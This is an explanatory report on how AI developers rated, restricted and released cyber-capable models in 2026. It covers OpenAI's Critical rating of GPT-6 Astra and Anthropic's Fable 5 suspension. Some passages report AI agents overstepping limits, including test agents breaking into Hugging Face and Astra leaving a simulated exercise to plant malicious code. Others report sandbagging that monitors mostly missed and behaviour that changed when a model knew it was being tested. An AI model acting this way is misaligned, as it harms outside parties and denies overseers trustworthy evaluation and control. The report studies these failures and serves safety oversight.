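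| 7 May | OpenAI previews GPT-5.5-Cyber | Vetted defenders of critical infrastructure |
| 2 June | Anthropic expands Project Glasswing | About 150 more organisations, once they meet its security requirements |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | The public (Fable 5); a small number of partners (Mythos 5) |
| 12 June | Anthropic suspends both models | Nobody |
| 26 June | The US government approves limited access to Mythos 5 | Some US organisations |
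| 1 July | Fable 5 returns | The public |

### OpenAI's precautionary rating

OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as a High model as a precaution. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company had no definitive evidence that the model met the High threshold but couldn't rule it out.

OpenAI had studied past cyberattacks that did severe harm, and concluded that each had required attackers to find advanced exploits, automate an attack from end to end, and work consistently enough to scale up or avoid discovery. It tested these skills with professional-level capture-the-flag challenges, its own cyber ranges and CVE-Bench, and set a warning score on each test. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to reach the warning score on every test.

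GPT-5.3-Codex's lead over its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, varied by test. The two models did equally well on the capture-the-flag challenges. On the ranges, GPT-5.3-Codex completed 12 of 15 scenarios and GPT-5.2-Codex completed 8, although one success in 16 attempts was enough to pass a scenario. On CVE-Bench, which tests consistency, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90 per cent and GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87 per cent. OpenAI had kept GPT-5.2-Codex below High because it wasn't consistent enough, so the warning score may lie between those two scores. OpenAI ran each of the 34 tasks three times, so the three-point gap represents about three of 102 attempts.

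The security company Irregular also tested GPT-5.3-Codex for OpenAI, with less striking results. The model solved 72 per cent of Irregular's challenges on finding and exploiting flaws, slightly fewer than GPT-5.2-Codex, and completed none of the multi-stage attacks in Irregular's CyScenarioBench.

The rating led OpenAI to add safeguards, but these hardly limited who could use the model. Logged-in users got its full cyber capabilities by default. OpenAI monitored their use and sent suspicious requests to GPT-5.2, which it considered less capable at hacking. Only users who often made high-risk requests had to verify their identity through Trusted Access for Cyber.

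OpenAI kept to this pattern in the spring. It also treated GPT-5.4 as High, according to VPNCentral's *OpenAI expands Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted defenders*. It released GPT-5.5 with its "strongest set of safeguards to date", according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). By 5 May, OpenAI had rated a model in its Instant line High for the first time (*GPT-5.5 Instant System Card*, 2026). OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) set out the principle behind the releases, that cyber capabilities should reach defenders broadly but access should increase with trust and safeguards.

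### What Anthropic found in Mythos Preview

Anthropic began using an early version of Mythos Preview internally on 24 February, after spending 24 hours checking that the model was unlikely to damage the company's systems. Six weeks later, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported that the model could find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and web browser when a user directed it to.

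The researchers put a program and its source code on an isolated machine and gave the model a one-paragraph prompt that essentially asked it to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, ran the program to check, and wrote a report with a demonstration exploit if it found one. Many copies worked in parallel on different files, starting with those most likely to contain flaws. Another copy then discarded the trivial findings.

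One flaw had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. When two computers exchange data, OpenBSD keeps a list of the stretches that haven't yet arrived, called gaps. An attacker can send a message about a stretch whose starting number is about two billion away from any genuine one. OpenBSD's arithmetic can't handle a difference that large, so the number is treated as both below the gap and above everything received so far. OpenBSD therefore deletes the only gap on its list, then crashes the machine when it tries to attach a new gap to the deleted entry. The flaw lets an attacker crash the machine but not take control of it. Carlini and colleagues ran the model on OpenBSD about a thousand times for less than $20,000 in total, and found several dozen other problems.

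The model also did much better than Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best, on tests that both took.

| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Working exploits for known flaws in Firefox 147 | 2 in several hundred attempts | 181 |
| Complete takeovers in about 7,000 runs on open-source software | 0 | 10 |
| CyberGym, reproducing known flaws from a description | 67% | 83% |

The Firefox result is the most dramatic, but attacking someone's browser would be harder than the test. According to Anthropic's system card, the test used Firefox's JavaScript engine without the sandbox and other defences that surround it in the real browser. Opus 4.6 had already found the flaws, and almost every success relied on the same two. When Anthropic removed those two, Mythos Preview still did better than the older models. Carlini and colleagues describe a harder case, in which the model chained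 four flaws in a browser and escaped both the browser's sandbox and the operating system's.

Anthropic said it had found thousands of serious software flaws. Outsiders could not check this claim at the time because software makers had fixed fewer than 1 per cent of the flaws, and publishing the rest would have helped attackers. Carlini and colleagues published digital fingerprints of some of the unpublished reports so that readers can later confirm that Anthropic had them in April. They also hired security professionals to review 198 of the model's reports by hand. The reviewers gave the same severity rating as the model in 89 per cent of cases and were within one level in 98 per cent. That is good agreement, but the sample may not represent the thousands of other findings because Anthropic sends the most severe ones to reviewers first.

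Outside testers also found limits. One group, which Anthropic doesn't name, reported that the model could attack small company networks with weak security but that it didn't find a new way out of a properly configured, fully patched sandbox.

### Who received the model, and on what terms

The first partners, about 50 organisations, could use Mythos Preview only for cybersecurity. Anthropic monitored them for misuse, such as developing computer worms, but didn't block requests automatically, because doing so could have stopped partners from testing their own defences. Partners could therefore get help with exploits in cases where public Claude models were meant to refuse.

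The organisations that joined in June came from more than 15 countries and from industries such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most of the new partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. By then the original partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws.

These terms resemble those for GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI offered to vetted defenders in May. But people outside Project Glasswing couldn't use Mythos Preview at all, while those who failed OpenAI's vetting or never applied could still use GPT-5.5 for legal research or ordinary programming and would meet refusals mainly on security work.

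### No published rule required the restriction

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview even though its own safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, would have allowed the release. Anthropic states in a footnote to the system card that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". Version 3.1 of the policy, which was then in force, doesn't cover hacking. Anthropic assessed the model for the dangers that the policy does cover and concluded that catastrophic risk remained low.

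The February rewrite made little difference here because version 2.2 hadn't required any particular restriction either. The cyber tier definitions in Anthropic's compliance framework don't require one. Anthropic said it restricted the model mainly because of its cyber capabilities, and also to let defenders use them first.

Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI had a cyber threshold and followed it. It released GPT-5.3-Codex after its Safety Advisory Group found the model's safeguards sufficient. Anthropic's restriction was tighter, but it was easier to reverse because no written standard determined when it should end.

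Mythos Preview might have met the part of OpenAI's Critical threshold that concerns zero-days. Its exploits for operating systems and browsers suggest that it did, although its failure to escape a well-configured sandbox is evidence against this. A Critical rating would have meant a pause in development, so OpenAI's framework, read strictly, might have restricted the model more than Anthropic's did.

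### How far apart the models were

OpenAI's February and March models were clearly weaker than Mythos Preview. In AISI's tests on The Last Ones, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 both did worse than Opus 4.6, which came second to Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview also succeeded in 29.2 per cent of runs on CyScenarioBench, where GPT-5.3-Codex had solved nothing.

GPT-5.5 was much closer to Mythos Preview in its ability to find and exploit flaws. Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) reported in May that recent testing put the model nearly level with Mythos Preview. The two models also performed about equally on AISI's expert-level tasks.

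*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a later analysis by the research group Epoch AI, gives two reasons why such comparisons had made the models look more alike than they were. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners. Both models also scored close to the maximum on several tests, so those tests could show little difference between them. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of them tests of exploit development, into a single index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. The partners' version of Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (margin of error 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 about three (1 to 5 months). These ranges overlap, but Mythos Preview also did better on newer and harder tests.

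Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws is less certain than its advantage in exploiting them. Epoch AI found that the number of serious flaws recorded by 21 large organisations was 142 per cent above the 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and an older model might have found many of the same flaws on that budget. Mythos Preview also found only one minor flaw, and raised four false alarms, in curl, a heavily checked data-transfer program whose maintainers had already used several AI tools on its code.

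The uncertainty matters less for Anthropic's decision than it might seem. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, May 2026) lists exploit development as one of the main reasons for the limited release. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues were most concerned that the model could turn flaws into exploits and combine them into complete attacks, and the evidence of a large advance is strongest for these abilities.

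### Capability, safeguards and policy

Differences in capability explain most of why Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview while OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4. A company applying a single standard to all three models could have made the same decisions.

The difference in capability explains less of the contrast with GPT-5.5, which was weaker than the version of Mythos Preview given to partners but about as capable as the early version. Anthropic did not have to decide how to release a model at quite that level. Claude Opus 4.7, which it released to the public, scored far below GPT-5.5 on AISI's expert-level tasks. So there is no direct evidence of what Anthropic would have done with GPT-5.5, or OpenAI with Mythos Preview.

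The June releases give a better test of how much safeguards mattered. Anthropic released the same underlying model to the public as Fable 5, with strict classifiers, and to partners as Mythos 5, with fewer restrictions. That model is modestly better at cyber tasks than Mythos Preview, so if ability alone had determined Anthropic's April decision, the company would have kept the new model from the public too.

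Anthropic had planned such safeguards since April, when it wrote that public models with strong cyber capabilities would block prohibited requests and most high-risk ones. But it was still building them in the month before the launch, when it moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on the problem. OpenAI had started earlier. It had worked for months on its safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex, and by April it had been running them for two months.

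Whether safeguards are ready is also a matter of judgement, and the companies' policies differed on this. On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that a general release of Mythos-level capabilities needed safeguards that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built yet. By then, OpenAI had been selling GPT-5.5 for nearly six weeks, with safeguards it considered good enough for a model somewhat below Mythos level.

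A week later, Anthropic released Fable 5. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted how quickly the company had gone from saying no safeguards were sufficient to offering a public version. The two positions don't quite contradict each other, because Anthropic had described the challenge as making safeguards both strong and precise, and it made Fable 5's strong at the expense of precision, so they blocked many harmless requests. Even so, the company must have been close to launch when it wrote that adequate safeguards didn't exist.

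By June, both companies offered a guarded model to the public and a more permissive one to vetted defenders. When Fable 5's classifiers block a request, Anthropic passes it to the weaker Opus 4.8, much as OpenAI had passed suspicious requests to GPT-5.2. The main remaining difference was how much security work each company's public model would do.

### Why Fable 5 went offline

The US government caused the interruption. On 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive covering Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order barred all foreign nationals from using the models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everybody.

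According to Anthropic, the letter gave no specific details of the government's security concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by researchers at Amazon, one of its Glasswing partners. The researchers had prompted Fable 5 in a way that got past its safeguards, and it identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable ones, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model it tried, including Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. The jailbreak had therefore given attackers nothing new, and it would presumably rate 0 on the severity scale that Anthropic published after the dispute. Anthropic, which the order hurt, produced these results and wrote the scale. It also says that CAISI tested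 the safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong.

The underlying disagreement was about how badly a safeguard must fail before a model should come off the market. Anthropic argued that no developer can prevent every jailbreak, and that recalling models over narrow ones would stop nearly all new releases. It had aimed to make broad jailbreaks very hard to find and to detect attacks quickly. To do this, it required customers to let it keep their data for 30 days. Before the launch, testers from governments and private organisations had spent thousands of hours on the safeguards without finding a jailbreak that unlocked a wide range of cyber capabilities.

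One argument for the government's caution, whether or not officials used it, is that the output of the first jailbreak couldn't show what the next one might release. The flaws described in Amazon's report may have been minor, but the report showed that a user could get past Fable 5's safeguards, and only those safeguards kept the public from using the abilities of Mythos 5. A similar failure in GPT-5.5 would have exposed a weaker model.

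Anthropic responded to the report with a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time. The classifier also interrupts harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that officials can test both before a broad release. It also promised to report significant jailbreaks, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and join the software-flaw clearinghouse created under a June executive order.

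The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, after 19 days offline. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the Commerce Department dropped its licence requirement once Anthropic agreed to the security commitments. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, described the settlement as a "fragile truce". The dispute concerned the strength of the model's safeguards, and the government settled it as an individual case. Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that the government applied a cyber threshold to the model.

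### Caution, marketing or a shortage of computing power

Observers have interpreted Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview in different ways. In *Claude Mythos*, Zvi Mowshowitz took the company's stated reason seriously. He contrasted the decision with OpenAI's initial refusal to release GPT-2, an early language model that turned out to be harmless. He argued that OpenAI had acted on a general worry, whereas releasing Mythos Preview would have given anyone with a credit card zero-day exploits for nearly all the world's software.

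The timing supports this reading, because software makers had yet to fix more than 99 per cent of the flaws Anthropic had found, and each week of restricted access gave them more time to do so. Anthropic also gave up the income it could have earned by selling its best model to the public. Epoch AI set out to test whether the claims were exaggerated, and concluded that if such capabilities were widely available, defenders would probably have to patch much faster to avoid a large increase in successful attacks.

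One possible explanation is that Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview as marketing, since calling a product too dangerous to sell also advertises it. The Decoder asked whether the model really was too dangerous to release. Sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on many tests and that no catastrophe had followed its release. But GPT-5.5 had safeguards and was worse at writing exploits, which weakens their argument. Curl's lead maintainer had better evidence, because he had seen no sign that Mythos Preview found more advanced problems than earlier tools did. His experience is relevant to whether Anthropic overstated the model's ability to find flaws, but it is little evidence of why the company withheld it. Anthropic could have acted out of caution and still welcomed the publicity.

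The third reading is that Anthropic lacked the computing capacity to serve the model to the public and presented a shortage as a safety measure. There is little evidence for this. When Fable 5 returned in July, many subscribers could use it for only half of their weekly allowance, and after 7 July they had to use credits. Those limits suggest that Fable 5 was expensive to run, but they applied to a different model three months later. In April, Anthropic was offering its partners up to $100 million worth of use, and it could have limited public demand by charging more. Its capacity may have grown between April and June, so a shortage remains possible, but its safeguards also changed in those months, and those changes are much better documented.

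## What did OpenAI do when a model reached its highest cyber level?

OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra, strengthened its protections and then released it to the public, keeping the most advanced hacking help for vetted users. On the night of 6 August 2026, after a few days of test results, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical ability, its highest cyber level, in the model. It announced this the next day, confirmed the rating on 1 September and released the model two days later. By mid-November, at least three more OpenAI models had the same rating.

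### How strong the evidence was

OpenAI's older tests had become too easy to show whether a model was Critical. According to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI replaced the capture-the-flag challenges and CVE-Bench, which it had used to judge the High level, with harder benchmarks. The table compares Astra's best scores with those of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol, both of which OpenAI rated High. GPT-6 Sol is a cheaper model released after Astra, on 22 September. Astra's ExploitGym score comes from Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*.

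| Test | Task | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC-bench Pro | Find flaws in browsers' JavaScript engines | 79.1% | 66.3% | 85.4% |
| ExploitGym | Turn a known flaw into a working exploit | 30.3% | 22.1% | 42.4% |
| OpenAI's set of recent V8 flaws | Exploit flaws from June to August 2026 | – | 5.5% | 31.5% |
| SRE-Bench, four attempts | Work out how a program functions without its source code | 68.7% | – | 99.2% |
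| Sandbox Bench | Break software similar to that in OpenAI's own systems | 1 of 22 | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| CyScenarioBench (Irregular) | Complete a long attack scenario at least once | 6 of 10 | – | 9 of 10 |

Astra did best on every test. Its lead over GPT-5.6 Sol was smallest on SEC-bench Pro, at six percentage points, and largest on Sandbox Bench, where it had ten times as many successes. The table doesn't show a score at which the Critical level starts. OpenAI gives numerical warning levels for its biology tests but not for these cyber tests, so the rating depended on how its staff weighed the results.

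OpenAI suspected that Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench came partly from memory, so it built a test from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra's success rate on these was 31.5 per cent, although differences in scoring may explain part of the gap between the two results. During the test, Astra also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported before.

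Two longer tests come closest to the wording of the Critical threshold. OpenAI's security experts gave Astra a goal, a program's source code and some common research tools, then supervised it without offering any ideas. Astra could use up to 64 subagents, or helper copies of itself. In the first test, it broke out of a browser's sandbox after 29 hours, but the experts found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the public version's protections. They told Astra to adapt its exploit to the public version, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. In the second test, Astra took at most 12 hours to find several unknown flaws in the kernel of a hardened operating system and build an exploit that gave an ordinary user full control. OpenAI reported the flaws to the software makers and withheld the products' names.

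Irregular's results were more mixed. Astra found and exploited unknown flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases, including one that let a stranger read and change data in a widely used database system. On CyScenarioBench it succeeded in 59 per cent of runs on average, about twice Mythos Preview's 29.2 per cent in the spring. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven challenges in the hardest group. In shorter exercises, it succeeded in every simulated network attack but in only 52 per cent of attempts to evade detection.

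OpenAI's threshold for its highest cyber level requires exploits for "many" hardened, critical systems. Astra's exploits covered only one browser and one kernel, and Irregular's results suggest that the best-protected targets were still out of reach. A company eager to release the model could have argued that it was only High. OpenAI chose the stricter rating, and AISI's later results on the Zero Energy range supported that choice.

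### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI had already slowed parts of Astra's training before August because of an accident with other models. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The incident later led to legal action. Based on later tests, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the break-in, but the agents were running inside the company with reduced safeguards.

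Limits on release could not have prevented this, because OpenAI was running the agents itself. Even a policy as strict as Project Glasswing restricts only outsiders' access, so the developer's own tests would continue.

Testers also have a good reason to reduce safeguards, because they can't measure how well a model writes exploits if it refuses to write them. So the test for whether a model has crossed a cyber threshold can be dangerous, and the developer has to run it before knowing which safeguards the threshold requires.

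### What changed inside the company

After the break-in, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks, including part of Astra's, while it isolated its training systems and expanded monitoring. It then resumed smaller-scale work under stricter controls. From 7 August, it added further measures for Astra:

- It paused internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet the new security requirements.
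- It required isolated test environments, with restricted access to networks and tools, and recommended similar controls to outside testers.
- It monitored all work in which Astra could use tools, including training and tests.
- It encrypted saved versions of the model's weights and tightened control over who could use them.
- It required Astra models to pass alignment tests, which check whether a model stays within its instructions, and to go through a period of restricted use before staff could use them widely as coding agents.

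Because Astra was a Critical model, OpenAI had to have sufficient safeguards in place during development as well as before release, and had to halt development until it had specified them. OpenAI followed the procedure for release, in which its Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation and its leadership made the final decision.

It is less clear that OpenAI followed the rule on development, because it paused only the work on Astra that fell short of the new controls. On 28 August, four days before it announced the Critical rating, it restarted a large training run for a future version of Astra. OpenAI had its new safeguards ready in time if the rule applies only from the date of the rating, but if the rule applies from 7 August, development continued while the company was still putting some controls in place. Astra had presumably gained some of its abilities before anyone tested for them,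 so part of its training probably took place without Critical safeguards.

OpenAI deserves some credit for acting on a suspicion in August instead of waiting for proof. But outsiders can't check whether the new controls met a Critical standard, because OpenAI's published summary of its internal safeguards report doesn't give the result that would have been good enough. The summary also omits other details that might help attackers.

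### What users could do with Astra

The public could use Astra for ordinary work and for defensive tasks such as checking code for security problems. OpenAI let only users in Daybreak, its trusted access programme, use it to run large-scale automated searches for flaws or develop exploit chains. Under a stricter setting for high-risk accounts, Astra refused most dual-use security requests, including many it normally answered.

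OpenAI also extended its internal monitoring to the public release. The monitors check for harmful actions that the user didn't request, such as deleting data or copying it elsewhere, and can pause or end a conversation. In ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, users can sometimes review what happened and let the work continue. OpenAI warned that the safeguards would occasionally interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

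Daybreak makes the largest difference to work with exploits. In OpenAI's tests, Astra with ordinary access completed 2.4 per cent of requests for a proof-of-concept exploit, which shows that a flaw is real. With Daybreak Blue, the lower tier, it completed 92 per cent. For simulated attacks on a client's systems, the figure rose from 7.4 to 76.9 per cent. Blue is therefore more useful to defenders than OpenAI's August figures for advanced requests suggested, since Astra completed only 3.5 per cent of those even with Blue.

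At launch, OpenAI gave only a limited set of organisations Daybreak access to Astra for defensive work. It kept its full cyber safeguards on and planned to expand access in phases.

Daybreak Red, the higher tier, covers offensive work as well as more advanced defence, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*. It requires separate approval. In early September, Red customers were still getting GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI's developer guide, *Daybreak Red*, lists as the default model. So for the first two months after Astra's release, OpenAI's most capable model refused most advanced requests, and a less capable model accepted nearly all of them.

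Some organisations can benefit from Daybreak through a security company instead of applying directly. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) reported in June that security vendors in a new partner programme could use GPT-5.5 with trusted access in their customer products and services. Cisco is among the companies exploring this, according to OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*. OpenAI also offers defenders $1 billion in credits, according to its *Daybreak* page, compared with the $10 million it had committed earlier.

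### GPT-6 Cyber and GPT-6.2

On 5 November, OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Cyber, a model with Astra's ability and fewer restrictions. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, the company trained it to find and confirm exploitable flaws while staying within limits set by the researcher. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) summarises the company's results. The model wrote working exploits for 948 Linux flaws, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol using the same tools. It also found 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla, the browser's maker, classified as high severity. On ExploitGym it scored 48.5 per cent, six percentage points more than Astra.

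OpenAI gave GPT-6 Cyber the same Critical rating as Astra but restricted it much more tightly. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, reported that only a small number of approved customers would get it at first, because of concerns that it could greatly increase cyberattacks in the wrong hands. According to Bot Mutiny, these customers belonged to Daybreak Red, and OpenAI planned to extend access to the rest of that tier. At OpenAI, a model rated Critical can therefore be released publicly or to only a few customers.

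Hale (2026), in *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*, reported on 29 September that GPT-6.1 was likely to face delays. On 17 November, OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol and rated both Critical for cybersecurity, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). Eight weeks earlier, it had rated GPT-6 Sol only High. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) again has a section on internal deployment, the kind of use that had gone wrong in July.

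### Whether the safeguards were enough

OpenAI argued that Astra's safeguards addressed both misuse by people and harmful actions the model might take on its own. In a test of misuse, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of cyber requests designed to get around its training, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The test did not include the classifiers that protect the public version. Four private firms, which had more information about the safeguards than an ordinary user would, also looked for jailbreaks and found none that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious failure.

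OpenAI tested for the second danger with a setup inspired by the Hugging Face break-in. It gave models very hard ExploitGym tasks and planted a tempting target in the surrounding system, which they had no permission to enter. Without its public safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the target in 55.4 per cent of runs, while Astra never did. OpenAI also replayed 54,218 of its staff's coding tasks with each model in a simulation. Its monitor flagged 34 serious cases of unwanted behaviour by Astra and 73 by GPT-5.6 Sol.

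Much of the evidence for the opposing case comes from outside tests and admissions in the same system card. AISI put Astra in simulated hacking exercises where internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra went outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs (about 12 per cent), including by trying to slip malicious code into other people's software projects. This was the kind of behaviour OpenAI was trying to prevent, although Astra never attacked the planted target in OpenAI's own test. An explicit ban reduced the number to 2 of 500 runs. AISI cautioned that Astra often considered whether the exercise was simulated, and might behave differently if it believed the targets were real.

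Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had a similar difficulty. In 41 to 51 per cent of samples, depending on the setting, Astra's written reasoning showed awareness that it was being tested. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

Monitoring has weaknesses too. OpenAI told Astra to deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide it. A monitor that read only the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11 per cent of the deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. If a model did this without instructions, OpenAI wrote, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". This affects every cyber threshold that depends on test scores, because a low score is reassuring only if the model was trying. The public monitoring system also runs alongside the model, so harm can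 occur before it intervenes, and it can't pause some requests made through OpenAI's API.

OpenAI replies that Astra mostly evaded monitors when testers told it to, and that monitors with access to its actions did much better than those with access only to its reasoning. OpenAI regards monitoring as a second layer of protection behind the model's own alignment.

OpenAI's case is stronger on misuse than on Astra's own behaviour. Several outside teams tried hard to break the misuse safeguards and failed, but OpenAI's automated searches found new jailbreaks that produced help with exploits, which the company then addressed. There is no equally convincing test of how Astra behaves when it detects no sign of testing.

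### What Astra would have triggered elsewhere

Other companies would probably have placed Astra at or near the top of their scales, but their rules would have required different things. These conclusions are based on the wordings and promises described earlier, and each company might interpret its own text differently.

Microsoft would almost certainly have rated Astra Critical. OpenAI's experts gave the model a goal but no ideas for reaching it, so a beginner with the same tools and budget could presumably have obtained similar exploits from a version without safeguards. That would give a low-skilled person meaningful uplift in finding and exploiting major flaws. Microsoft would have had to add safeguards and security, and to pause if it couldn't reduce the risk enough. Its executives could also have weighed the benefits to defenders, so they could have approved a release much like OpenAI's.

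Meta would probably have found that Astra met Cyber 2, since it exploited flaws in a browser and a kernel that their makers didn't know about. The main doubt is whether it did so reliably. Cyber 1, the takeover of a well-protected company network, was less certain in September because Astra had trouble avoiding detection, but AISI's Zero Energy results later made it more likely. If Meta had judged the risk high, it could have released Astra once safeguards reduced it to moderate. If Meta had judged the risk critical, it would have had to stop development and limit access to a few experts, which is stricter than anything OpenAI did.

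Whether the model would have reached Google DeepMind's level depends on expected harm. OpenAI planned its safeguards around scenarios such as an exploit that spreads by itself through a widely used system, or an intrusion into international finance that costs billions of dollars. Even a small rise in the chance of such an attack would greatly increase expected harm, so Google DeepMind would probably have found that the model reached its level. It would then have had to protect the weights and write a safety case before release, but its 2025 commitments did not require it to halt development. A safety case for outside release would also have done little to prevent an accident like the one at Hugging Face.

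Anthropic had the weakest written obligation, since only its compliance framework covers hacking and that framework's tiers specify no restrictions. It would probably have put Astra in Tier 1, as it did Mythos 5.1, because Astra's 52 per cent success at evasion is only weak evidence that it could maintain access to a defended network. In practice, Anthropic would probably have released Astra as it released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, with a safeguarded version for the public and a more permissive one for partners. OpenAI had done something close to this by November with Astra and GPT-6 Cyber.

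## What have Google, Meta, xAI and developers of open-weight models done?

Google gave its strongest models of autumn 2026 to vetted defenders before releasing them to the public, much as Anthropic had done in April. xAI limits how often its models answer harmful requests, regardless of how good the models are at hacking. The leading Chinese developers of open-weight models give up control over who uses a model once they publish it.

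### Google's early warnings

Google DeepMind calls its cyber threshold a critical capability level and sets a lower alert threshold as an early warning. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Report*, Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the alert threshold in 2025 but not the critical level. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports the same result for Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026, although that model was better at hacking than its predecessor. ConductAtlas' archive entry, *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, adds that the existing safeguards stayed active. Google offered both models to the public.

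In the same month, OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex High because it couldn't rule that level out. Google's alert and OpenAI's precautionary rating both reflect uncertainty about whether a model has reached a threshold, but a reader would naturally take the alert to mean that it hasn't yet and the rating to mean that it has.

Google judges how close a model is to the critical level by estimating how much the model would reduce the cost of a serious attack. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* describes how staff studied several high-impact attacks, worked with experts to estimate what each step had cost, and asked how far foreseeable advances in AI could reduce those costs.

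Suppose an attack on a hospital costs $200,000: $20,000 to research the target, $100,000 to find a flaw and write an exploit, and $80,000 to move through the network unseen. A model that makes the research ten times cheaper saves $18,000, or 9 per cent of the total, while one that makes the exploit ten times cheaper saves $90,000, or 45 per cent. The method therefore gives more weight to skills that cut a large expense. But estimating harm from these savings requires another assumption, because nobody knows how many more gangs would attack hospitals if the cost fell by 45 per cent.

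Google's models stayed above the early-warning level but below the critical level from mid-2025 until at least February 2026. The warning became less informative over this long period, because getting the same result for each new model doesn't show how close the models are to the critical level.

Google issued version 3.1 of its framework on 17 April 2026, according to Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety*, ten days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The newsletter article *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes two main changes. Google added "tracked capability levels", which call for assessment and proportionate safeguards before a model reaches a critical level. It also raised its security standard for misuse risks to cover insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. The 2025 version aimed to stop professional but opportunistic thieves.

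The second change probably matters more for hacking. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses biological and loss-of-control risks against both tracked and critical levels, but assesses cyber risk only against the critical level.

### Gemini 4 and the defenders' head start

Google restricted access to Gemini 4 in a way it hadn't with earlier models. On 1 October, *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that Google was first giving Argon to a select group of trusted defenders through its Fairwind Program. Google said the model had found a critical flaw in software that hospitals use around the world. Four weeks later, Google did the same with a stronger model, according to *Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first* (Constantin, 2026).

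The head starts were short. By early December, Google DeepMind had announced that Carbon was available and had opened Argon to subscribers of its AI Pro and Ultra plans, so defenders had Argon to themselves for less than ten weeks and Carbon for less than six. Anthropic's partners had Mythos Preview for nine weeks before the public got Fable 5.

OpenAI released a safeguarded version of GPT-6 Astra to the public immediately and made defenders wait for a more permissive one, the reverse of Google's order. Google's order lets defenders look for flaws before criminals have any access to the model, even through a jailbreak. But everyone else has to wait, including people who want the model for work unrelated to security.

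Google's published scores put Carbon ahead of Astra, which OpenAI rated Critical.

| Model | ExploitGym | SEC-bench Pro | CWE-bench |
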